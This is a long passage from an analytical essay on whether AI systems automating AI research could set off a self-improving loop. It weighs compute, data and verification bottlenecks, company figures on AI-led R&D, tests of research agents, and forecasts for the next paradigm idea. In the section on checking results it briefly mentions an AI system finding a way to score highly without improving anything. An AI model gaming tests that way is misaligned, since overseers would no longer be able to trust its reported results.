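Even the tenfold gain depends on what people do after AI replaces them. Suppose that in a team of 100 specialists, 90 refine existing methods and ten look for basic ideas. If AI replaces the 90 and they leave, the search for basic ideas is no faster. If they join the other ten, that search gets ten times the labour. Its output rises tenfold only if λ is 1. If λ is 0.6, output rises about fourfold, and probably less if people who are good at tuning a network aren't equally good at inventing a new one.

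A tenfold or even a fourfold gain is large by the standards of research. It would still be a one-time gain, without the loop described in the previous sections, because the human part doesn't grow when A does. For further gains, AI has to take over more of the remaining work. If the share it can do rises from 90 to 95 percent, the limit doubles from tenfold to twentyfold, and at 99 percent it reaches a hundredfold. Small advances in the last few tasks would therefore matter more than large advances in tasks AI already does well.

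Cooperation between people and AI could make partial automation more valuable than these figures suggest. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the point at which a company's AI systems could make as much progress without people as its people could without AI. Because people and AI have different strengths, together they might make ten times as much progress as the people alone, though that figure is a guess. A company at that point would already have a much wider bottleneck, even if its AI was still worse than people at some important tasks.

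### Does research get harder too quickly?

Thorstad thinks diminishing returns will stop any self-improvement loop long before it brings AI far beyond human intelligence. He points to medicine, where a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He argues that machines can't escape this by being better researchers, because once someone has made the easy discoveries, the remaining ones are hard for any researcher.

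Thorstad is right that AI researchers would face diminishing returns, but the growth equation already includes them, since any positive β means that progress gets harder. The loop would die out only if progress got harder faster than the workforce grew. Thorstad uses Moore's law as a leading example of falling research productivity, yet its r of about 5 is far above the threshold. If chips had done the research themselves, and the number of researchers had grown in proportion to chip density, chip progress would have accelerated enormously. So even an 18-fold fall in research productivity doesn't show that a loop would die out.

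A stronger form of the objection is that β may not stay constant. Researchers may exhaust one group of ideas and find that the next is much harder. Suppose AI researchers start with r at 1.5, as in the right-hand column of the table, but β rises from 0.4 to 0.8 after five doublings. The fifth doubling takes about seven months, then each one takes longer until the tenth takes a year. The explosion has ended, as Thorstad would expect, but A has grown a thousandfold in less than eight years.

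Thorstad is arguing against the claim that machines will become many orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he accepts that diminishing returns may not be a severe problem for research that goes only modestly beyond what we know. If AI needs only a modest improvement to begin finding new principles, his argument does not rule out the middle route. It is a stronger objection to the idea that the same loop would then continue to superintelligence.

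He also warns against confusing computing power with intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear improvement. The same applies to A, which measures efficiency, so even explosive growth in A could bring a fairly moderate rise in ability. Since the first reasoning models, each tenfold gain in effective compute has added about 13 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that rate, a thousandfold gain in A would add about 40 points, a very large change that matches the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. At the slower rate that held before reasoning models, it would add only about 17 points.

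### Experiments need compute

AI researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and greater intelligence doesn't make the chips run faster. If only one experiment in 20 now leads to an improvement, a researcher who always chose the right one would get 20 times as many improvements from the same computers. More intelligence couldn't increase that gain unless each experiment needed less computing power.

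How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025 with data on four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) from 2014 to 2024. They compared how much each company spent on researchers and on research compute as the prices of the two changed. In their basic model, researchers and compute could replace each other fairly easily. Their second model accounted for experiments on leading systems needing more compute as those systems grow. In that model, researchers and compute were complements, so more of one was of little use without more of the other. Data from so few companies can't show which model is right.

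As a middle case, suppose research effort is compute to the power 2/3 multiplied by labour to the power 1/3. If compute stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises effort by only 26 percent. A summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives growth rates of 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for labour and 1.1 for algorithms. With these weights, total effort has grown at about 1.15, so efficiency has doubled roughly 0.96 times for each doubling of effort. Because AI labour has a weight of only one third, the effective r is roughly 0.32. On these numbers, software alone can't produce an explosion.

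AI researchers could get more out of their experiments by checking code for errors before they run it, stopping failed runs early and testing ideas on smaller models. But tests on small models can miss important ideas. The transformer had only a modest advantage at small scale, so researchers who relied on these tests might well have passed over the most valuable change of the last fifteen years.

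Compute can also grow. If the compute for experiments and the compute for running AI researchers grew at the same steady rate, then on the figures above, efficiency would grow about 1.4 times as fast as compute. With a fixed number of people doing the research, it would grow 0.64 times as fast. AI labour would therefore more than double the rate of progress without an intelligence explosion. Scarce compute is a good reason to doubt that superintelligence will follow within months of the first AI researchers, but it gives us little reason to think that AI can't widen the bottleneck.

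The estimates have a related problem, which is that gains that depend on scale would shrink if compute stopped growing. Forethought suggests that algorithmic progress might then be half as fast, which would halve r and could very plausibly prevent an explosion. Progress may slow by even more than half, since Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the past gain in pretraining to changes that depend on scale.

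### Where would the data come from?

Forethought is much less worried about data. It concedes that today's methods would need a vast number of examples of every job, which might take decades to collect. It expects AI researchers to solve this by finding a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. They could develop it on tasks inside a data centre, such as programming and mathematics. Learning algorithms often transfer well to other tasks, even though trained networks usually don't. For example, AlphaZero's algorithm mastered both chess and Go, and researchers designed the transformer for text, and others later used it for images and sound.

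AI also needs training data to become good enough at AI research. Recent improvements have brought this data closer to the level of human experts. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models. Once AI is better than the experts, they have nothing more to teach it, so it has to produce better examples itself, for instance by thinking about a problem for a long time and training on the result.

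New ideas would cause another delay. Present models can work well with the transformer because people have written millions of explanations, discussions and programs that use it. If an AI system invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and the system may have to generate many varied examples before the next model can use the invention properly. Forethought calls this delay the paradigm tax. Refinements of the transformer would mostly avoid it, but a new working principle would face all of it, so automated research might be much better at refining the transformer than at replacing it.

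Forethought expects these problems to slow the loop without stopping it from accelerating, because they lengthen every step by about the same proportion. If doublings that would have taken 12, 10.4 and 9.1 months each take 50 percent longer, they take 18, 15.7 and 13.6 months, which still get shorter. But the argument depends on that proportion staying roughly constant. If the multiplier started at 1.5 and grew by 15 percent with each doubling, every doubling would take about 18 months and the loop would not accelerate. Good examples may well become harder to produce the further AI gets beyond human level, and nobody has data on how quickly. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the time the process takes, but this is an informed guess.

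### Who checks the results?

A larger workforce produces more ideas, and someone has to find the good ones. Suppose AI researchers propose 1,000 changes to a training method, of which ten are real improvements. Nine of the ten pass a quick test, but so do 5 percent of the others, so only nine of the roughly 58 changes that pass are improvements. If the researchers become ten times as productive, they get ten times as many improvements, but also ten times as many changes that pass the test and don't help.

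If the errors are random, researchers can remove most of them with little extra work by repeating the test on just the 58 changes, which leaves about eight good ones and two or three bad ones. Repeating the test doesn't help when the same cause produces the wrong result every time, as when an AI system has found a way to get a high score without improving anything. Researchers then have to suspect that the test is broken and use a different kind.

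Forethought replies that setting a hard problem and verifying the answer is easier than solving it. Human experts already build practice tasks on which models learn to outperform the experts. Much AI research is also easier to verify than to do, because a better method usually produces measurably better results.

It is less true of new principles, which often perform badly at first. In the earlier example of methods A, B and C, an automated laboratory that kept only what beat the current best result would have thrown away B and C. People make this mistake too, but they sometimes persist with an idea for years because they believe in it, which is how neural networks survived. AIs doing research would need similar judgement about which failures deserve more time, and they can't learn it from quick benchmarks. Developers could reserve some compute for ideas that still perform worse than existing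 methods, but they would have to decide when to give up on each one.

### A ceiling on refinement

All the calculations so far assume that there is always something left to improve. Thorstad points out that people have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for a long time, and the best of these methods may already be close to optimal.

If refinement has a limit, faster research only reaches it sooner. Suppose refinement can make present methods at most a hundred times as efficient, and r is 1.5 up to that point. A fixed human workforce would reach that limit in about 17 years, and AI researchers in less than five. Both would end up with the same methods, unless the AI researchers could then do something that the humans couldn't.

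People need far fewer words than a language model to become fluent, which suggests that much better learning methods are possible. But it doesn't show that engineers can reach such a method by making small improvements to gradient descent on a transformer.

The outcome depends on what AIs doing research can do once refining existing methods reaches its ceiling. There would be very many of them, and they would be cheap to run, because the refinements that led to the ceiling would also have made AI more efficient. If they are even moderately good at looking for basic ideas, far more work would go into the search than people could ever do. Cunningham and colleagues consider a less favourable case, in which AI improves quickly at particular kinds of optimisation but not at finding every type of algorithmic improvement. Self-improvement would then be fast for a while before stalling, and the search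 for basic ideas would still go only as fast as people could do it.

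## Has the bottleneck begun to widen?

Whether AI is already speeding up AI research depends on the kind of research. By late 2026, AI systems had become very good at improving things a computer can measure, such as the speed of a program. There was little evidence that they could choose research questions well, and a researcher who chooses a question or looks for a new principle may not learn for years whether the choice was good. Refining existing methods consists largely of measurable improvements, while a new paradigm idea depends much more on the choice of question.

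### Improving what a computer can measure

In 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, which improves programs almost without human help. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the system builds further changes on the best ones. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one calculation used to train its Gemini models 23 percent faster. This shortened the whole training by only 1 percent, because the calculation had taken up about a twentieth of the time.

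Anthropic runs a similar test on each new model. The model gets code that trains a small AI system and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

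This doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast. The company warns that the result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and engineers have probably removed most of the waste from the code that trains leading models. The comparison between the two Claude models is more informative, because both started from the same code. The comparison with people covers a day's work at most, and Anthropic gives no figure for what a person could achieve in a month.

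Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. If those were 60 and 80 percent, for example, a method that brought the strong model to 75 percent would close three quarters of the gap. In the experiment, two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

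The agents designed all the experiments, though people chose the problem and the scoring. The agents also had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the two researchers. More seriously, the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, but an automated search on small models could easily find many improvements that shrink or disappear in large ones.

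Cunningham and colleagues report mixed results from other tests of AI research skills. Recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging. Agents that optimise a program on their own may quickly use up the easy gains. If so, a large first improvement would be weak evidence about the next year's progress.

### How much work do AI companies delegate?

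Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its own research and development AI does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index, which draws on Slack messages and other internal records. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where no AI is used, to AL5, where AI does all the work by itself. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

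By this measure, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* still gave the August figure.

In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls this the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. The index is good evidence that Anthropic's staff delegate much more than they used to, but it measures who does the work, not how fast the research advances. If Claude's 26 percent took no human time and nothing else changed, the same staff could do only about 1.35 times as much. Anthropic also used its own models for the ratings, so an outside check of a sample would be useful.

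Other figures from Anthropic look more dramatic. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company added to its main codebase in May 2026, and in the second quarter a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Some of the work would also never have been done without AI. For example, in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years.

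OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated research intern. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) uses the term for a system that can handle clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. OpenAI used its own measurements to decide that it had reached this goal. Fortune (2026) contrasts the intern with the company's target for March 2028, an automated researcher that could set its own research questions.

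By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI counts eight hours as a workday, so this is about 25 hours of running time, or roughly one agent working around the clock for each person at work. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An hour of an agent's time can be worth much less than an hour of a person's, for example if the agent spends it on a mistake, or much more. At Anthropic, Claude once took about two hours to find the obscure setting that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, a search that would normally have taken two or three days.

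OpenAI also used an AI system to classify how its researchers' tasks turned out. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. This fits OpenAI's definition of an intern, which includes human direction, but it means someone still had to notice when the agent was going wrong.

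Even agents that need this much help can do a large share of a researcher's work. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) notes that many of an AI researcher's tasks, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, would take a person only a few hours. Clark thinks current systems can handle all such tasks.

### Has research itself become faster?

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much Claude Mythos Preview helped them. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Yet in August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its pace.

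People often misjudge how much AI helps them. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, although it had made them 19 percent slower. They used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is probably out of date, but people may still misjudge the effect. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* raises this problem in its assessment of an earlier Anthropic report. METR also criticises that report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

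Even if the staff really did produce four times as much, research could speed up by far less. One reason is that people tend to do the most valuable work first. Suppose a team's second-best project is worth half as much as its best, the third-best a third as much, and so on. A team that goes from finishing ten projects to finishing eighty does eight times as much work but creates only about 1.7 times as much value.

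Shared equipment also limits how many experiments researchers can run. Suppose a team can prepare ten experiments a week and its computers can run twelve. If AI lets the team prepare eighty, it can still run only twelve, so the number of finished experiments rises by a fifth. The team can gain more by choosing the best twelve of the eighty, but only if it can tell which they are. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any earlier month since January 2025, when the company started counting. However, OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown a lot, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from AI.

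People can become a bottleneck too. Anthropic found that its staff couldn't review code as quickly as Claude wrote it and had many more new ideas and tools than they could pursue. OpenAI likewise expects the overall pace of its research to lag behind its use of agents.

Naam presents evidence that task lengths inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than METR's trend predicted, which is another reason for caution. That evidence covers June to October, whereas OpenAI reports rising success rates from January to July, so both could be right if progress slowed in the summer. OpenAI restricted its most capable models for security reasons in July and August, which may have contributed to any slowdown.

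These figures also affect the estimate of how strongly AI research feeds on itself. Cunningham and colleagues got their figure of 9 percent more productivity per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index by taking the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported and spreading it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8:

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Anthropic's statement in August implies that the real gain was less than twofold. If so, each point added less than 4.5 percent, under a third of the 15 percent the loop needs to sustain itself.

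But the average may hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues cite an OpenAI statement that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in the six months before July 2026. If research became twice as productive and the whole gain came from the last five points on the index, each of those points added about 15 percent. The available data can't rule out this case, in which the loop would already be at the threshold even though the average over all 16 points was far below it.

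The bottleneck seems to have begun to widen for refinement, though by less than a factor of two at the one company that has published such an estimate. That is a large effect for a technology that only recently became able to write whole programs, but it is far smaller than one would expect from the figures for code and agents.

### Choosing what to try

Anthropic has also tested its models' judgement. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various models only the session up to the detour and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then decided whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51 percent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

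Anthropic had picked these moments because the researchers had made mistakes, which favoured the models. When it ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher had already made a strong choice, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, a model that won 64 percent of the first kind and 20 percent of the second would win about 42 percent overall. It would win more than half only if researchers were on a poor path about two thirds of the time. Still, a model that often spots a better option when a researcher has gone wrong is useful as an adviser. The decisions were also fairly small, such as how to find out why a training run kept crashing, so the test is weak evidence of whether Claude could choose a field's next big question.

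In OpenAI's data, very little of what its agents write is high-level planning. This is weak evidence that the agents have poor judgement, because a plan is usually much shorter than the code that carries it out, and researchers may prefer to make the plans themselves.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested larger decisions. The team took one research question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas language models can take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data an AI model receives have changed in character since its training. The agents couldn't look up the answers because neither paper was public. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model,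 and additional money for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if they were reviewing for a conference.

They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed their coauthors beforehand, and nearly all of those who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable and resembled the human authors' early ideas.

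The agents did much worse once those hypotheses ran into problems. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tested several signals that might reveal a change in the data, found none that worked well, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed its paper, called this "a huge leap". AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, often for the same reasons as the human reviewers. The agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

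This weakness would matter a great deal in a search for paradigm ideas, because most attempts fail and someone has to judge whether the idea was bad or the test was too weak. The agents gave up their most ambitious hypotheses after small tests with little data, and new working principles often do badly in such tests at first.

However, two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The human authors had worked for months, compared with six days for the AI. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. When they repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes. But they couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, and both companies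 have released better models since.

Agents based on Claude did very well on Anthropic's safety problem and very badly here, although in both cases they worked for days on a question that nobody had fully answered. The safety problem came with a score that showed the agents whether they were making progress, whereas Kirgis and colleagues' agents received only written reviews, which they used poorly. The lack of a reliable score may therefore have hurt them more than the length or technical difficulty of the work.

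Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers might remedy this by using AI reviewers' verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning, if those reviewers can recognise weak research. But the reviewers in this study saw only bad papers, so it is unclear whether they would have recognised a good one.

### Do AI-generated ideas work?

Experts can also rate research ideas before anyone tests them. In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford recruited more than 100 researchers who work on language models and related subjects. Some wrote ideas, and others rated human and AI ideas without knowing which were which. The raters judged the AI's ideas more novel than the experts', though perhaps slightly less feasible.

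In a 2025 follow-up study, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out one randomly assigned idea, and other experts then reviewed the results. Scores for the AI's ideas fell much more than scores for the human ideas. The human ideas then scored higher on many measures, so an idea can apparently sound original and still not be worth carrying out.

The AI ideas in these experiments came from a 2024 model, so current models may do better. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Trehan and Chopra that still found weaknesses in how AI systems chose research and carried it out. Along with the results of Kirgis and colleagues, this suggests that AI systems have little trouble producing plausible first ideas, but more trouble predicting which ideas will survive a serious test and deciding what to do when one fails.

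### Would a new proof be evidence?

Mathematics might seem to be an exception, because AI systems have proved results that nobody had proved before. Many of these results solve problems from the hundreds that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left open. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them, but the model had only found already published solutions. Three months later, the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI had solved problem 728 more or less by itself. Nobody found that proof in earlier publications, though people did find similar results with similar proofs. AI systems have become much better at mathematics since then.

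A computer can check a proof written in a formal language step by step, which makes this evidence unusually reliable. But the check doesn't show whether the formal statement matches what Erdős meant to ask or whether the proof contains an idea useful elsewhere, and someone also had to choose the problem.

Matrix multiplication shows the difference between a new result and a new principle. The ordinary way to multiply two 2×2 tables of numbers takes eight multiplications, and mathematicians generally assumed that was the minimum. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to use seven. Applied twice, his method multiplies two 4×4 tables with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a method that needs only 48 when the entries are complex numbers. It was the first improvement on Strassen's method for that case in 56 years, but it refined a known principle, because Strassen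 had already shown that such savings were possible.

However, AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system from 2022, rediscovered Strassen's method from scratch by searching for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. A search can therefore find the method behind a breakthrough once someone has asked the right question and defined a score. The hard part in 1969 may have been suspecting that two-by-two matrices could be multiplied with fewer than eight multiplications.

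Researchers looking for a better basis for AI also know what they want, which is a method that learns more from less compute or data. A replacement for the transformer would be a program too, so an AI system could in principle find it by searching. But a computer can check a method of multiplying matrices almost instantly, whereas a new way of training AI may show its advantage only in a very expensive run. A new proof is therefore good evidence that AI can find something unfamiliar when the goal is clear and answers can be checked quickly, but much weaker evidence that it could find a paradigm idea when few tests are possible and early results are misleading.

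### From narrow skills to broad ones

Anthropic concedes it is unclear whether current training methods can produce good judgement about which problems matter. If they can't, it says, progress might require a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer. But it adds that such ideas arrive years apart and that most progress in between is incremental, so people could concentrate on choosing the research direction while Claude did nearly everything else.

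Cunningham and colleagues warn that rapid progress on benchmarks might not bring the broader abilities that people need. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* makes the related argument that getting good at most things takes practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise. Automated researchers couldn't easily invent that data either, because they couldn't judge success at tasks they didn't yet understand.

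Skill at raising benchmark scores could still lead to broader abilities. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system that only tries to raise its scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and updates the system's weights while it is in use. Such an algorithm would be useful well beyond the benchmark and could give models some of the practice they now lack. The system might find it without good taste in research questions, provided people had chosen benchmarks that reward fast learning and the algorithm's advantage showed up in tests the system had the resources to run.

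## If a new paradigm idea is needed, how long is the wait?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander estimates a one in four chance that an advance as big as the transformer will arrive within three years, and the same chance that one as big as deep learning will arrive within five. He disputes the reasoning of many sceptics, who think AI needs a new paradigm idea and infer that superintelligence is too far away to worry about.

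### Alexander's estimate

Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about T more. To see where it comes from, assume that we live at a random moment in the gap between two breakthroughs. The share of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If T years have passed and t remain, that share is T/(T + t), and a longer wait would make it smaller. So

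P(wait longer than t) = T / (T + t)

The probability of waiting longer than t is one half when t equals T, so the median wait is T. It is three quarters when t is T/3, so the wait has a 25 percent chance of ending by then.

| Last breakthrough | Years since (T) | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
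| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander points out that people who expect language models to reach AGI without a new paradigm also think it will take about three to five years. Someone who thinks an idea is missing therefore can't dismiss the possibility of AGI soon.

But the same formula gives a 10 percent chance that the next idea as important as the transformer is more than 81 years away, and the average wait is infinite. Anyone who uses the law to support the possibility of an early arrival should also take seriously the possibility of a very late one.

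### Is elapsed time good evidence?

Some readers objected that these forecasts depend far too much on when someone makes them. Alexander lists no landmark between 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010, so in 2009 Lindy's law would have given a median wait of 42 more years. The breakthrough came the next year. In 2018, when the transformer was a year old, the same rule would have given a 50% chance of another breakthrough like it within a year, but nothing has replaced the transformer since.

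The median forecast is too short during the first half of a gap and too long during the second half, so the errors balance over the whole gap. This is true of a gap of any length, so the law can be right on average without containing any information about AI.

More of the history can be used. Suppose breakthroughs come at random at some constant average rate, and that every rate seemed equally likely beforehand. If there have been n breakthroughs in S years, counting the one that started the clock, then

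P(wait longer than t) = (S / (S + t))ⁿ

With a single breakthrough, this is Lindy's law again. The results depend heavily on which events count.

| Breakthroughs counted | n | S | Chance of another within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer only | 1 | 9 | 36% | 53% |
| Modern deep learning only | 1 | 16 | 24% | 38% |
| Early neural networks (1958), backpropagation (1986), transformer | 3 | 68 | 19% | 34% |
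| All six landmarks on Alexander's list | 6 | 68 | 35% | 56% |
| His four landmarks since 2010 | 4 | 16 | 66% | 86% |

The last row is less encouraging than it looks, because two of its four landmarks, chatbots and reasoning models, are spin-offs by the definition used here. Modern deep learning is also a doubtful case, because researchers achieved it largely by training known kinds of network on more data with faster chips. The third row is stricter and includes backpropagation, which Alexander leaves out. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight in a many-layered network contributed to the error, and gradient descent in large networks depends on it.

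Even the strict count gives about a one in five chance within five years, so Alexander's main point still holds. But he compiled his list by looking back from today's language models, so it also leaves out ideas that excited researchers and led elsewhere, such as support vector machines, a method of classifying data that was very popular around 2000. The next big idea could also lead elsewhere. If only one in three such ideas is the one AI needs, reaching a 25 percent chance of the necessary transformer-sized advance would take nine years instead of three. If AI needs two new ideas, the wait is longer.

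Neural networks were held back for decades by a lack of data and computing power. If that is what usually delays an idea, the next one could come sooner than these figures suggest, because both are now plentiful.

### More researchers, harder discoveries

The next idea may be harder to find than the last, but Alexander argues that fields usually gain researchers over time, which keeps the interval between advances roughly constant. Since the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, he expects the wait to be shorter than an estimate based on Lindy's law.

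Moore's law fits his description, because chip makers kept up a steady pace by expanding their research effort 18-fold. But they spent most of that effort on a design they already had, and AI researchers may be doing the same. Suppose the field grows tenfold while the share of researchers looking for a replacement for the transformer falls from 20 to 4 percent. Only twice as many people are then looking for one. If the next idea takes three times as much work, the wait gets 50 percent longer.

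If few people have seriously looked for a successor to the transformer over the last nine years, their failure to find one is only weak evidence that one is hard to find.

### From the idea to a useful system

A new idea doesn't improve AI until someone has built a good system with it. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander argues that developers spent most of that time scaling up, and that the next interval should be shorter because they now have the computers.

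He is probably about half right. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, after training it with more than ten thousand times as much compute as the largest model in the original transformer paper. That added compute accounts for the first three years. In the next two and a half, OpenAI had to turn a program that continued text into one that answered questions. It found in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on human feedback, to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. More computers might have sped that work up, but they would not have replaced it.

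ChatGPT is a late endpoint for measuring the wait, however, because Google was already using a transformer called BERT to interpret search queries by 2019, two years after the transformer was invented. Ho and colleagues found that growth in compute contributed more to the improvement of language models between 2012 and 2023 than better algorithms did.

Existing data centres would help with some ideas more than others. Their chips are very good at multiplying large tables of numbers, and the transformer succeeded partly because it needs little else. A method built on analog computing might need new chips, which take years to design and manufacture. At least one alternative seems to avoid this problem. Ineffable Intelligence, a company founded by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver, will use Google Cloud and Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo’s David Silver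 puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

Data could cause more delay than chips. OpenAI found GPT-3's training text on the internet, but a system that learns by acting needs an environment to act in, and someone has to build that environment.

If development still takes two and a half years, a new idea has to arrive within the next two and a half years to be in use within five. Under Lindy's law, the chance that a transformer-sized idea will arrive that soon is 22 percent, compared with 36 percent for one arriving at any time in the next five years.

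The calculation also assumes that nobody has had the idea yet. Researchers introduced attention three years before Vaswani and colleagues built the transformer around it, and they had described versions of backpropagation well before it became widely known in 1986. The missing idea may already be in a paper that few people have read, in which case the wait is for someone to notice that it works.

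### How much compute does a discovery take?

Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to know whether legal limits on compute would slow AI research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and estimates how much compute went into the experiments in the paper that introduced each one.

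The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. A machine with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40 percent of its top speed, could repeat them in under four hours. About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Nine needed almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so the researchers didn't have to train a model to show that the result was correct.

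However, compute requirements are rising. Among innovations that used significant compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 percent interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP, 25,000 times as much as the transformer.

These figures understate the compute that discovery takes. Barnett could count only published experiments, which leaves out the failures, and he warns that confirming an innovation at large scale often takes much more compute than the original paper used. Nearly all of his 36 innovations are refinements, so the evidence on paradigm ideas is essentially one case, the transformer.

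The transformer is a worrying precedent because much of its advantage appeared only at large scale. Another idea with the same property might look no better than existing methods in a small test, and its inventors would probably give up on it.

The remedy is to test more ideas at a larger scale, which big companies can afford. Fifty tests of 10²⁴ FLOP each would take half as much compute as a single leading training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If an H100 costs $2.50 an hour to rent and runs at 40 percent of its top speed, each test would cost about $1.7 million. That is too much for most university groups to spend on an idea that is unlikely to work, so it matters whether others will fund these tests.

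### Who is funding alternatives?

Investors have put a surprising amount of money into companies that want to replace large language models or go beyond them.

Yann LeCun's world-model company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. AMI Labs' chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said the company is starting with fundamental research and, unlike a typical AI startup, can't release a product in three months.

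When the company received the money, it had no product or research result of its own, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. LeCun and some of his future staff had published a relevant model for images and text in December 2025. It had 1.6 billion weights, and it reportedly matched the best 2-billion-weight models at understanding images and needed nearly three times fewer operations to decode its answers. That is a respectable gain for a small model, but weak evidence of how well the approach would work in a large one.

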